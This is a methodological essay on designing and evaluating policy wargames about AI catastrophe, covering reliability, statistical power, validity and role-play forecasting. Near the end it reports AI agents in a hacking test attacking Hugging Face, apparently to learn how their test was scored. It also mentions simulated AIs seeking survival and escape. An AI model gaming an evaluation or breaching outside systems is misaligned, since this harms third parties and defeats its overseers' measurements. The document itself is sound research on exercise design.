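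The researchers measured two beliefs that most workshop questionnaires would merge. Self-efficacy is how easy people think it is to take an action, and response efficacy is how much good they think it would do. For personal actions, the workshop lowered self-efficacy by 5 percentage points and raised response efficacy by 12. For example, participants came to think that voting for environmentally minded candidates was more effective but harder. Self-efficacy fell by about twice as much among people under 35.

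Peisker and Schinko suggest that the workshop showed people how much they disagreed, especially about cars. One participant wrote that it was "difficult to bear" how little the group understood one another on the content, because he or she had come to appreciate the others. A workshop on AI catastrophe could easily have a similarly mixed effect, leaving people more convinced that an international agreement would help but less convinced that anyone could negotiate one. If so, a single question about support for an agreement might show no change.

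These results are tentative. The number of respondents fell from 188 in the first survey to 62 in the second, and the people who kept answering may differ from those who stopped. Disappointment may also have affected the answers of applicants who missed out. The second survey measured only short-term effects. Nobody received the workshop's material without attending, so the study cannot separate the effects of what participants heard from the effects of what they did together.

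### Games and discussions with larger samples

*When citizens and researchers learn from a serious game* describes a preregistered experiment (the researchers published their plan in advance) with a large sample of the Swiss population. Playing an energy game had no significant overall effect on efficacy or on support for energy policy, but it did shift support for expanding particular energy sources in the direction the game implied. This should concern designers of AI games. If a game's rules make inspections work well, players may leave in favour of inspections because of a number the designer chose.

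Li and colleagues offer the clearest evidence on when opinions change. They recorded participants' views after a short briefing, after a seven-minute task and after the group discussion. The views of people who reflected with the chatbot shifted by an average of 0.42 points during the task and 0.55 during the discussion, counting shifts in either direction. For those who watched the video, the average shifts were 0.24 and 0.70 points. From start to finish, the average shift was about the same in both groups, at 0.73 points for the chatbot group and 0.79 for the video group.

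So a few minutes of thinking alone might have produced some of the change that an organiser credits to discussion. The experiment cannot show how much, because everyone went on to a discussion. It also ended that day, so it did not test whether the changes lasted. Participants first answered after the briefing, so the experiment cannot show the briefing's effect either.

Control groups are practical for AI topics as well. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an event in October 2025 at which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on AI systems that make decisions about things like jobs and housing. The organisers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67, respectively. The law has little to do with catastrophe risks, but the design doesn't depend on the subject being discussed.

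### Four private answers and a group that only reads

An organiser can combine the strengths of these studies by asking every participant the same few questions privately before the briefing, after it, after play and about six weeks later. A randomly chosen half of the recruits play, while the rest only read the scenario and the updates that players receive between turns. If the updates depend on what players do, each reader can get those from one particular run of the game.

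Here are some invented results, showing average support out of 100 for giving the government the power to shut down data centres.

| | Before briefing | After briefing | After play or further reading | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 40 | 52 | 66 | 58 |
| Readers | 40 | 52 | 55 | 50 |

An organiser who surveyed only the players, at the start and end of the day, would report that the game raised support by 26 points. But 12 of those points came with the briefing, before anyone had played. Readers then rose by another 3 points, which is the effect of the later updates and of answering the question again. Play itself added the remaining 11:

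(66 − 52) − (55 − 52) = 14 − 3 = 11

Six weeks later, players are 8 points above readers, so most of the effect of play has lasted.

The 11 points still combine the effects of discussion, decision-making, deference and playing a role. A third group that discusses the same material without roles or decisions would separate the effect of discussion from the rest. The 12 points for the briefing are less certain, because everyone received it and some people change their answers for no reason. A few recruits could read an unrelated article instead. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* used a similar comparison in its survey, randomly assigning experts one of four texts, including a magazine article about AI that avoided AGI and existential risk.

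The first questionnaire should be short. Li and colleagues asked only for people's position at the start, because further questions might have prompted them to think about the issue. As a result, they had no baseline for measures such as confidence. For a catastrophe exercise, it is probably enough to ask how likely the event is, whether the participant supports the main policy, and whether that policy would be feasible.

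The plan needs more people than most AI exercises have had. One persuasive player can sway a whole group, so sixty players in six runs are closer to six independent observations than to sixty, and an 11-point difference could be due to chance. Organisers who ask identical questions can pool their results with little extra effort.

If a minister wants to know how officials would react to a crisis tomorrow, organisers should report the answers participants gave before the briefing. For considered advice, the answers given six weeks later are better, particularly if participants can still explain why they changed their minds.

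## Reliability: whether another run would give the same result

Reliability is the extent to which an exercise gives the same result when the organisers repeat it. Suppose twelve officials work through the payment-system crisis on Tuesday and recommend shutting down the country's data centres. On Wednesday, another twelve work through the same crisis and recommend against it. A minister who hears only about Tuesday's session will think that officials favour a shutdown.

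Organisers have to say which result they are calling reliable. If both groups asked for emergency stocks of cash, the list of needs may be reliable even though the decision on the shutdown isn't. The decision might also vary a lot from group to group, while naming China as the culprit reduces support for a shutdown by about the same amount each time.

A reliable result can still be wrong. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a set of Napoleonic wargames with AI players in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game, probably because the AI was reproducing the historical record.

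### Why runs differ

| Source of variation | How it could change the decision on a shutdown | What organisers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Players | One group includes a former banker who describes the panic a shutdown would cause | Assign people to groups at random |
| Facilitator | One chair asks for a decision after twenty minutes, and another lets the group talk for an hour | Give every chair the same script and timings |
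| Referee | One rules that the first attempt at containment failed, and another that it half worked | Write the ruling in advance, or have a second referee check the log |
| Wording | One briefing offers to "shut down" the data centres, and another to "isolate" them | Read out the same printed text |
| Chance | A die decides whether the AI agents reach the power grid | Use the same rolls in every run, or hold many runs |
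| Changes between runs | After the second run, the organisers add a milder option | Finish testing first, then freeze the design |

Small changes to the instructions can have large effects. League and Dawson had AI models play two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The players set their own goals and avoided war, and they avoided it again in a second version where one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear strikes. They ran each version only a few times, so they treat the instruction as one possible explanation that needs a proper test.

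Human players also respond to small cues. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, report that in early tests of their nuclear game, a superficial resemblance between an invented country and a real one changed how people played. They redrew the map and avoided a "red" country. An organiser who renames a fictional AI company between runs could cause a similar change without noticing.

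Some variation between runs is beyond anyone's control. League and Dawson note that players' physical and mental state changes from day to day, and a group that meets after lunch on a Friday may be less patient. Some players also ignore the game's stated goals. Letchford and colleagues saw players provoke their opponents, fire nuclear weapons at random, or work towards a peaceful three-way tie that the scoring made impossible.

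### When variety helps and when it gets in the way

An exploratory game is meant to find issues nobody has listed yet, so differences between groups are useful. If four groups of security analysts produce the same list of needs, running another such group is probably not worthwhile.

The reliability of an exploratory game depends mostly on whether its list of issues is complete, which organisers can check by counting how many new issues each run adds. If four runs add 20, 9, 4 and 1, the list looks nearly complete for the kinds of people who have played so far, but a fifth run with hospital managers could still add another 12.

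In a comparative game, which Bartels calls an alternative conditions game, any difference between groups other than the one under study makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose the organisers hold four runs, two in which China caused the crisis and two in which AI agents did. Both groups in the AI version choose a shutdown, and neither group in the China version does. Even if the cause made no difference, and two of the four groups would have chosen a shutdown in either version, chance would put both of those groups in the AI version one time in six.

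Random assignment helps because the former banker is as likely to end up in one version as in the other. Groups will still vary, so the organisers also need enough of them for such differences to average out. If 30% of groups would really choose a shutdown when China is to blame and 60% when AI is, the organisers need about 40 groups per version for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. That is a large difference, and a smaller one would take more groups.

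Organisers who want both kinds of result can use the early runs to explore, then settle the script and start counting.

### What a few runs can rule out

Reports often mention that no group did some particular thing. If each run has a probability p of producing an outcome, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with never having seen the outcome:

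p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Number of runs | Highest likely rate of an outcome that never appeared | Chance of seeing at least once an issue that a fifth of groups would raise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 89% |
| 26 | 11% | 99.7% |
| 43 | 7% | Over 99.9% |

So if none of four groups suggests asking the army to deliver cash, it is still possible that half of all such groups would. An issue that a fifth of groups would raise has a 41% chance of not coming up in any of four runs.

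Unanimity among so few groups is weaker evidence than it seems. All four of RAND's Robot Insurgency groups wanted a back channel to China, but that result is compatible with as few as 47% of such groups wanting one. The warning that AI agents might control the telephone network came up in one run out of four, and the 95% confidence interval for how often it would come up runs from under 1% to about 81%. One appearance in four runs is almost no evidence of how common the concern is, so analysts should judge the warning on its merits.

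These calculations assume that every run has the same chance of producing the outcome, that runs do not influence one another, and that the notetaker would have recorded the outcome if it had occurred. Real series often break these assumptions. Players talk to colleagues who took part the week before, and one facilitator may steer every group past the same subject. In 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team delayed the most advanced AI because of immediate safety worries, but the same three people refereed them all, and not every game offered the choice. The 7% in the table therefore implies more certainty than that finding supports.

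The calculation also applies only to the kind of people who played. If a think tank recruits all its players from its own mailing list, another hundred runs will only give a more precise estimate of what the people on that list would do.

### Why 48 players may count as 11

In four runs with twelve players each, 60% of the 48 participants might support a shutdown. A survey of 48 strangers would be more informative, because people in the same run hear the same arguments from the same colleagues.

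Statisticians estimate how many independent people a clustered sample is worth by dividing the number of participants by a correction:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of players, m is the number in each run, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in their answers that comes from which run they were in. If ρ is 0, people in the same run are no more alike than people in different runs. If it is 1, everyone in a run gives the same answer. With ρ at 0.3:

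48 / (1 + 11 × 0.3) = 48 / 4.3 ≈ 11

The value of 0.3 is illustrative. If ρ were 0.05, the 48 players would be equivalent to about 31 independent people, and if ρ were 1, they would be equivalent to 4. Organisers can estimate ρ from private answers, but only roughly with four runs. If they assign players at random, ρ should be close to zero before anyone has spoken, then rise as the group talks.

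The formula also shows that organisers should add runs rather than enlarge each group. With four runs, doubling each group to 24 players raises the effective number only from 11 to 12, and no group size can raise it above 13. Splitting the original 48 players into twelve groups of four raises it to 25. This has a limit, because very small groups have less expertise to draw on.

The formula assumes that the groups are about the same size, that ρ is the same in each, and that the runs are independent. It applies to averages of individual answers. If each group instead makes a single decision together, four runs provide four observations, whatever ρ is.

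### SIGNAL: hundreds of games without a referee

The few exercises that have been run as many times as these calculations require come from research on nuclear crises. *Next-generation wargames*, by Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, introduced SIGNAL, a game that researchers can repeat hundreds of times because it needs no referee.

Three players each run an invented country, called Green, Purple or Orange, on a map of hexagons. Over five rounds they compete to build infrastructure, gain resources and avoid losing territory. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons, and Orange has slightly better resources instead. At the start of each round, players put tokens on the places where they might act and spend resources to lay cards face down. The back of a card shows whether it is for building, a conventional attack or a nuclear one, so rivals can see a threat without knowing the exact plan. Players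 then take their actions one at a time, and fixed rules determine the results. They can bluff, trade and form alliances throughout the game.

Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, used the online version to study whether "tailored" nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. Tailored weapons have limited effects. The ones in the game were a precise low-yield warhead and a warhead that disables infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. Green and Purple had only high-yield weapons in 209 games, and had tailored ones as well in another 216. The games produced 1,275 player records. Reddie and Goldblum also ran a survey that used similar scenarios.

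The presence of tailored weapons made escalation significantly more likely in the survey, but the effect was smaller in the game. In both, people tended to use low-yield weapons in place of high-yield ones.

Even 425 games can be too few to detect a modest effect. If about half of the games with ordinary weapons ended in nuclear use, a study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of roughly 14 percentage points, and would usually fail to detect a change of 5 points. Letchford and colleagues also found that players seldom chose either of the tailored weapons. Players who ignore a new weapon will behave much like players who don't have it, so the weak effect may partly reflect how little these weapons were worth under the game's rules.

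SIGNAL also shows that fixed rules do not guarantee the same results in a different setting. The three countries won about equally often online, but Orange won much more often in the face-to-face board version. Letchford and colleagues couldn't tell whether people played the board game differently or whether about thirty board games were too few to give a reliable result. The board game took four hours and had no time limits on each phase, while the online game took about one hour and had strict limits. A team that moves an AI exercise from a conference room to video calls should treat it as a new version and not pool the results until it has compared the two.

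The designers added a trial round with temporary opponents after learning that, without one, more players made poor choices in the first round that affected the rest of the game. Some of the variation in unpractised groups therefore comes from differences in how well players understood the rules, which organisers rarely want to measure.

### The International Crisis Wargame: 115 teams in four conditions

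Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used groups of players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, so their experiment is a closer model for simulated cabinet meetings than SIGNAL, whose players mostly act alone. They recruited 580 players, most of them senior professionals, at universities, military colleges and laboratories in several countries, and online.

Teams of four to six played the cabinet of "Our State", whose neighbour "Other State" has seized a disputed region. Both countries have nuclear weapons. In a second scenario, Other State invades and prepares its nuclear forces. Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned the intelligence each team received. A team might learn that it could disable Other State's nuclear command systems with a cyberattack (an "exploit"), that Other State could do the same to it (a "vulnerability"), both, or neither. Every team received two handouts that looked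 alike, so that only the content differed.

Each team wrote a plan in its own words and also chose actions from a list of sixteen. Nobody played Other State or ruled on whether a plan worked, and a team's actions in the first scenario did not affect the second. All teams therefore faced the same situation at the same point in the game, which would have been impossible if a referee had responded to their earlier moves. However, this meant the game could measure only how teams first respond to a crisis, not how the crisis would develop.

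| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Schneider and colleagues conclude that confidence in one's own cyber weapon is more dangerous than fear of the enemy's. Many theorists had expected the opposite, because they thought a vulnerable country would strike before it lost the ability to.

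If the conditions were about equal in size, each had at most 29 teams, so 21% is around six teams and 11% around three. All nine teams that used nuclear weapons had the exploit. If the exploit made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 512, the same as nine coin tosses all landing heads. But a split of six to three or wider between the two exploit groups would occur by luck about half the time. The data therefore give good reason to think that the exploit mattered, but very little reason to think that adding a vulnerability made teams more cautious about nuclear use. The zeros in the groups without the exploit are also consistent with a true rate of up to about 10% in each.

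Players changed the game even though it was standardised. In the second scenario, just over 30% of the groups without the exploit wrote a cyberattack on Other State's nuclear command systems into their plans, and many made it central to them. This blurs the comparison, because some teams in the control group behaved as if they had the exploit. It is also one of the study's most interesting findings, since nothing in the briefing told those teams that such an attack would work. Schneider and colleagues learned of it only because the form had a space for free text.

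Another team could repeat the experiment. Schneider and colleagues published their data and a guide for facilitators, and the Hoover Institution's archive provides Schneider's *International Crisis Stability War Game* for teaching and research. Too little material has been released from any AI exercise covered so far for outsiders to repeat it.

### The dispute over standardised games

Wargamers have disagreed about reliability since the 1950s, when two divisions of RAND built rival political-military games (*Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, 2021). One division thought quantitative methods could make international politics predictable. The social scientists in the other thought politics was closer to an art, and that games should show how people use intuition and judgement. The argument resumed in 2019, when Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues debated SIGNAL's approach with its designers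 in *Science* (*Applying wargames to real-world policies*).

League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, make the current case for standardising wargames. They accept that teaching and exploratory games are useful, but criticise games that claim to test something. Most of the self-described analytic wargames they have reviewed did not properly calculate statistical significance, account for bias or include enough control runs. They say other sciences would not accept such small samples with so many uncontrolled variables.

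They also admit that controlling every variable with human players would take more runs than even a well-funded programme could afford. They therefore want to use AI players, which can complete hundreds of runs in hours. Their first study would use one fixed version of one model and one scenario, and would vary whether players choose their own goals and whether they pick moves from a menu or write their own. A few hundred runs could show which of these, if either, leads to nuclear escalation.

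However, repeating a game with the same AI model does not remove the model's biases. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak repeatedly while the butcher's thumb is on the scale. They also agree that games played only by AI provide far more information about the AI than about people. For organisers seeking stakeholders' views, AI players are probably most useful for testing the script. If changing "shut down" to "isolate" alters the decision in a hundred simulated runs, the wording is worth reviewing before any officials arrive, though a minister might not react to it as a model does.

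More than a year earlier, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) had argued in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* that looking for quantitative rigour in a wargame misunderstands the method. They were answering critics who wanted more analytic rigour in the games at the US Naval War College, where they teach and where two of the three researchers behind the International Crisis Wargame also worked. In their view, wargames are valuable for what people say to one another when a plan fails, and criticising them for not being driven by data is like criticising a historian for not using regression analysis. They worry that neat numbers will make people overconfident, and that players who face an algorithm will try to beat it instead of thinking about the enemy. War on the Rocks published similar advice to sponsors in 2016, saying that anyone who wants a number should probably use another method.

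Compton and colleagues object mainly to computer models that decide the results of battles, and a standardised game doesn't need one. Schneider and colleagues collected most of their data with handouts and forms. But the worry about restricting players' actions applies to any fixed design. Players in SIGNAL can't bribe a general, for example, and an AI game with a menu of six responses would leave no way to propose a seventh. Inkstick's *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* adds that when players keep going beyond the limits of a scenario, the critical issues may lie outside it. Researchers would miss this if the design kept players within those limits.

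Defenders of experimental games answer that strict rules leave plenty of room for creativity. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* makes the comparison with chess. The comparison is limited because chess players can find new combinations of moves but can't add a piece. In a crisis without precedent, the most valuable contribution may be an option that the game's designer never considered.

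How organisers should run a game depends on what they want to claim. Free play with varied groups is the best way to support an exploratory claim, such as "Here are eleven problems that officials raised". A comparative claim, such as "Officials cooperate with China when AI is to blame", needs random assignment and dozens of groups, even if the organisers think of gaming as an art.

An organiser with a limited budget can standardise part of the exercise. Every group could hear the same recorded briefing. Each player then privately fills in the same short form, and the group agrees on a first decision within twenty minutes. After that, the facilitator lets the players do whatever they like. Analysts compare runs only on the forms and the first decision, and use the rest to look for new issues. The form should have a list of options, so that they can count the answers, and a blank space like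 the one in which Schneider's teams described a weapon they didn't have.

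## Validity: whether results carry over to the real world

Validity is the extent to which a result means what the organisers say it means. If forty groups of officials all recommend shutting down the country's data centres, the result is reliable, but it may be a poor guide to what ministers would do in a real emergency, for instance because the players knew that no hospital would lose its records. Validity involves four separate questions.

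| Question | Usual name | How an exercise could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does it measure the view it claims to? | Construct validity | A player opposes the shutdown because she thinks a Treasury Secretary would, and the report gives this as her own opinion |
| Does the design support the causal claim? | Internal validity | Groups that blame AI agents choose a shutdown more often, but they also had a different chair |
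| Do these players stand for others? | External validity | Junior analysts agree on a shutdown within ten minutes, and experienced ministers would not |
| Do the results predict real events or choices? | Predictive validity | Players cut off the data centres on the first day, and a real cabinet waits for two weeks |

An exercise can be strong on one kind of validity and weak on another. The International Crisis Wargame randomly assigned intelligence to its teams, which supports its causal claim about cyber weapons, but nobody knows whether real cabinets would use nuclear weapons as often as those teams did.

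Roles make construct validity especially difficult. In an experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, people read identical papers about a legal dispute and estimated a fair judgement. Before reading, half learned that they would represent the complainant and half that they would represent the defendant, and each side interpreted the papers in its own favour. A player assigned the role of Secretary of War may likewise sincerely see a threat that she would have dismissed before the exercise. If the organisers want her own view, they should ask for it before they assign roles. If they want to know how the department would react, the bias may help, because real officials have it too.

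### Acting out real conflicts

The best evidence on prediction comes from the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong. They gave people descriptions of real conflicts, usually with the names disguised, and checked whether the participants reached the same decision as the real parties.

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) compared three forecasting methods. Some people read about a conflict and picked the most likely decision from a list. Game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically, picked from the same list. Others acted out the conflict. In a dispute over nurses' pay, for example, five people played two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Each read a description of their role and the dispute, and the group then bargained until it reached a decision or ran out of time. Their decision was the group's forecast. If time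 ran out, the players said what they thought the group would have decided.

Across six conflicts, role-play matched the real decision 64% of the time, compared with 37% for game theorists and 28% for unaided judgement. Random picks would have been right 27% of the time. In one of the six, which was about a drug company's board and had nobody playing the consumers, game theorists were right 84% of the time and role-players 76%.

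*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) left out the drug company case because it involved no interaction between opposing parties, and added three new conflicts. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for all eight conflicts.

| Conflict | Chance | Novices' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
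| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a regional telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers of a steel company, over new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee and her manager, over her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
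| Iraq and Syria, over the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and hospital management, over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did best in every conflict, though its individual percentages are rough because each is based on only 10 to 22 groups. The groups' most common decision was the right answer in seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the artists' dispute, where 13 of the 14 groups still chose either what the government actually did or something similar.

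Few people expected this. Before giving talks on the subject, the two researchers asked 77 academics, students, police educators, conflict managers and others to guess how accurate each method would be. The median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play.

Imagining the other side's position doesn't seem to be enough to predict its decisions. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) asked naval postgraduates and second-year students to imagine themselves in the roles of the parties to nine conflicts and forecast the decisions. The postgraduates were right 31% of the time and the students 33%, compared with 28% by chance. Groups that acted out the roles were right 60% of the time.

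In RAND's exercises, the players sit on the same American committee, so the departments can argue with one another much as the steel company's managers did, and the results may be some guide to what the US government would decide. But nobody plays China, so a player who predicts how China would respond to a call for help is thinking about a role that nobody is acting out. In Green and Armstrong's study, predictions made this way were hardly better than guessing.

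Role-play can also be useful when its most common result is wrong. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, recalls a negotiation over royalties between a journal's owners and its publisher. Unaided judges gave cancellation of the contract a 12% chance. In role-play, 42% of the negotiations ended in cancellation. Agreement was still the likelier result, but the real parties cancelled. A 42% chance of losing the contract would have been a good reason to prepare for it. Organisers of AI exercises should therefore report the runs that went badly even when most went well.

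### Objections and replication

Eight conflicts is a small sample, as Green acknowledges, and he chose ones for which information was readily available. The researchers wrote all the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts had ended, except those for the football and nurses' conflicts. Someone who knows the outcome may write a list on which the right answer stands out, but all three methods used the same list for each conflict, so this would not by itself favour role-play.

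According to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog review of a commentary by the researcher George Wright, a critic named Bolton objected to how Green had tested game theory and argued that designers need game theory to set up a role-play. The objection to Green's test has some merit, because there is no sign that the game theorists built formal models, and in the first study they spent under forty minutes on each conflict on average. The results therefore show that game theorists' quick opinions were poor forecasts, but not how well a formal model would do. That limitation matters little to an organiser choosing between holding a role-play and asking experts for their opinions.

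The role-players worked in groups, while most of the unaided judges worked alone, so some of the role-players' advantage might come from discussion rather than from the roles. Researchers could test this by asking groups to discuss and forecast the same conflicts without playing roles.

The work also comes from a few closely connected researchers. Armstrong had collected the role-play results for four of the six original conflicts. He also handled the 2002 paper for the journal and told Green in advance that it would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to reviewers' substantive concerns. Armstrong argued that the biases in the design mostly favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered and knew that their names would appear, whereas many of the students were a captive audience in class. He still thought it would be useful for a believer in game theory to repeat or extend the study.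 Green (2002) replied to his critics in *Embroiled in a conflict*, maintaining that their concerns did not threaten his conclusion.

The 2005 study is a partial replication. Role-players were right 63% of the time on the three new conflicts, close to the 61% for the five older ones, and the conflicts were of types that game theorists had tried to predict. But Green also ran this study, so the result would be much more convincing if a sceptic replicated it.

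### From a pay dispute to an AI catastrophe

Even if the 62% figure is right, it does not mean that an exercise on rogue AI agents has a 62% chance of showing what a government would do.

In Green's studies, the correct answer was always on a list, usually of three to six options. A cabinet facing rogue AI agents might shut down the data centres, negotiate with the company, call the Chinese government, combine these, or do something nobody has yet proposed. A forecast can also be wrong in more ways when it has to specify who acts, how soon and for how long.

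The descriptions given to role-players were also true. Green interviewed the people in the pay-grade dispute and had them correct his draft. An AI scenario describes events that have not happened, so players can react realistically to facts that turn out to be false. If the real agents spread more slowly than the fictional ones, ministers will have time for options the players rejected.

The parties in the eight conflicts were people with familiar interests, such as higher pay or more water, and students know roughly what a nurse wants. In a catastrophe, one of the parties may be an AI system, and players have no experience of being an AI system. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, the agents do not communicate, and Smith and colleagues report that players asked for some kind of psychological analysis of the AI's intentions before deciding how to deal with it.

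Finally, Green's role-players, like the players in AI exercises, started from a conflict that had already broken out. An AI exercise can therefore offer at most a conditional forecast of what officials may decide if agents like those in the scenario attack and the facts are roughly as described.

### Students, officials and real stakes

Many AI exercises use students or analysts because ministers are too busy to take part. Green's results are encouraging because most of his players were students, yet they reproduced the decisions of union leaders, company directors and two military dictatorships.

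Green also had ten negotiators, managers and mediators with relevant experience act out the nurses' dispute in two groups. Both groups were still bargaining when he stopped them after an hour and a half, and both then named the real outcome as the one they thought they would have reached. Most of the students settled within an hour, and 16 of their 20 groups reached the real outcome. Two groups of professionals are far too few to be sure, but if this pattern holds more widely, student players are a reasonable guide to which option a cabinet might choose and a misleading guide to how long it would take to choose it.

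Matching students to roles made little difference in the steel company case. In one session, Green gave the chairman's role to students who called themselves natural leaders, and the finance and planning roles to those who were good with numbers. Five of those eight groups were right, compared with five of the other nine groups.

Experience doesn't seem to help people who only watch. For *The Ombudsman*, Green and Armstrong (2007) collected 106 forecasts from experts and 169 from novices about eight conflicts. The experts were right in 32% of cases and undergraduates in 29%, according to *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Wright suggested that people may not see how their experience applies until they are caught up in a role-play. If so, former officials would be more useful playing a game than commenting on one they have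 watched.

This evidence doesn't show that students can replace officials in every kind of exercise. Most people have argued about money, but very few have had to decide whether a president may lawfully take over a company's servers. Officials know which agency has that power and which one will refuse to cooperate, so they are much better players when the goal is to list gaps in the law. RAND could check how much experience matters by comparing its four Robot Insurgency groups, since senior people in two of them played roles they had direct experience of.

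Another problem is that nobody loses an election or a relative because of a decision in a game. The Helsinki politicians complained that this let them play too easily. But in the Euphrates case, nine of the ten student groups found the same peaceful solution as the real governments, even though Iraqi and Syrian troops were massing on the border and war was an option. That is evidence against the usual fear that players will be reckless. The football players' strike and the nurses' dispute involved serious money, and players with nothing to lose still matched the real outcomes more often than not.

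Paying players is unlikely to make up for the lack of real stakes. Armstrong cites a review of ten studies that found little evidence that financial rewards make judgemental forecasts more accurate, although forecasting is a different task from playing a role. Green offered some of his students 25 New Zealand dollars, but a payment like that can't reproduce the fear of causing thousands of deaths.

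Fear might lead one minister to delay a shutdown, because she would be to blame for every patient who died during it, and another to order it at once, because he would be to blame for the next attack. Organisers can recreate some of this pressure, for example by requiring each player to sign the decision and then explain it to someone playing a bereaved relative or a hostile journalist. If players change their minds at that point, their earlier choice was probably a poor guide to what they would do in office.

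### What would never occur to anyone in the room

Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him is a point about validity. An analyst can carefully work through every branch of a scenario he can think of and still leave out the one that happens, and the finished analysis won't show the omission. In a 1961 article that Green quotes, Schelling argued that no straightforward analysis would produce a complete map of the routes a conflict might take, and that games generate this kind of complexity themselves.

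Other players help because different things occur to them. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of thinking of some unusual danger. If twelve players think independently, the chance that at least one of them raises it is:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46, or 46%

But a group's variety matters more than its size, because twelve people with the same training and the same reading do not think independently. In the extreme case, where either all of them think of the danger or none do, the chance that the group thinks of it is still 5%, the same as for one person.

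RAND's exercises usually lack a player acting as the opponent. An opponent has a motive to look for flaws in a plan and knows things the defenders do not, such as which systems the attackers have already entered.

Opposing players solve only part of Schelling's problem, however. They can surprise the other team, but an idea that occurs to nobody present will not come up. Someone playing an AI, for example, will tend to give it human aims or aims familiar from fiction. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the AI valued its own survival, and most players in that role would probably look for ways to escape or gain power. They might take a long time to think of breaking into another company to find out how a test was scored, which is roughly what OpenAI's agents seem to have done in July 2026.

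The referee's judgement also limits what an exercise can reveal. If she finds a player's idea absurd and rules that it fails, the results may leave out a surprise that the exercise produced. Organisers should keep a list of the moves the referee rejected and ask outside specialists afterwards which ones really were absurd.

### Crimson Contagion and other ignored warnings

Between January and August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion. In the scenario, returning travellers brought a new influenza virus from China to the United States, leading to a projected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths. Federal agencies, twelve states and many hospitals took part.

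The department's draft report, dated October 2019, described confusion about which agency was in charge, states that did not know how to request supplies, and an industry that could not make enough protective equipment. A few months later Covid-19 arrived, and American hospitals ran short of masks while states competed to buy them. The exercise had correctly identified several failures, but the government had not fixed them.

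A government could not have rebuilt its supply of masks between October and January, but it could have settled who was in charge. Britain had more than three years between Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic in October 2016, and Covid-19. The official report on Cygnus concluded that the country's plans and capability were not sufficient for the extreme demands of a severe influenza pandemic.

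Both exercises simulated the wrong disease. The British public inquiry into the pandemic concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong one because it had planned for influenza. The findings about supplies and responsibilities still carried over, since any large outbreak of a respiratory disease uses up masks and requires somebody to take charge. Anything that depended on the particular virus was less likely to carry over. For example, a group that plays through an influenza pandemic has little reason to practise developing a test for an unfamiliar virus, and test development went badly wrong in the United States in early 2020.

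The same probably applies to AI. If an exercise finds that nobody knows who may order a data centre to disconnect, that finding should hold in other scenarios, but a finding that electromagnetic weapons would stop the AI agents depends on what the agents are and where they run.

Governments and companies have ignored other exercises too. Armstrong's *Role Playing* (2001) retells how senior American officers used role-play to test the bombing of North Vietnam. They found that limited bombing would fail and that no bombing would be better than any. The President chose limited bombing, and it failed. In New Zealand, executives of Contact Energy acted out how rival electricity companies would behave in a new market. The behaviour was so different from what they expected that they disregarded it. One of the company's managers later told Green that the exercise had correctly predicted what happened,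 as they found out "to our cost".

These stories are good evidence that decision-makers can ignore a correct result, but much weaker evidence that exercises are usually correct. People retell them because the warning came true. They rarely write about exercises that warned of a shortage that never came, so we can't tell from these cases how often decision-makers should act on a warning.

Organisers can at least make findings harder to ignore. For each failure, they might name in their report one office to respond, a deadline for responding, and a way to check the fix. For example, someone could easily check whether it has been settled who may disconnect a data centre by phoning the responsible official six months later.

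### AI exercises and the events of 2026

RAND played Robot Insurgency in 2025, and the Intelligence Rising findings come from games that ended in July 2024. All of these games took place before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to understand how the test was scored.

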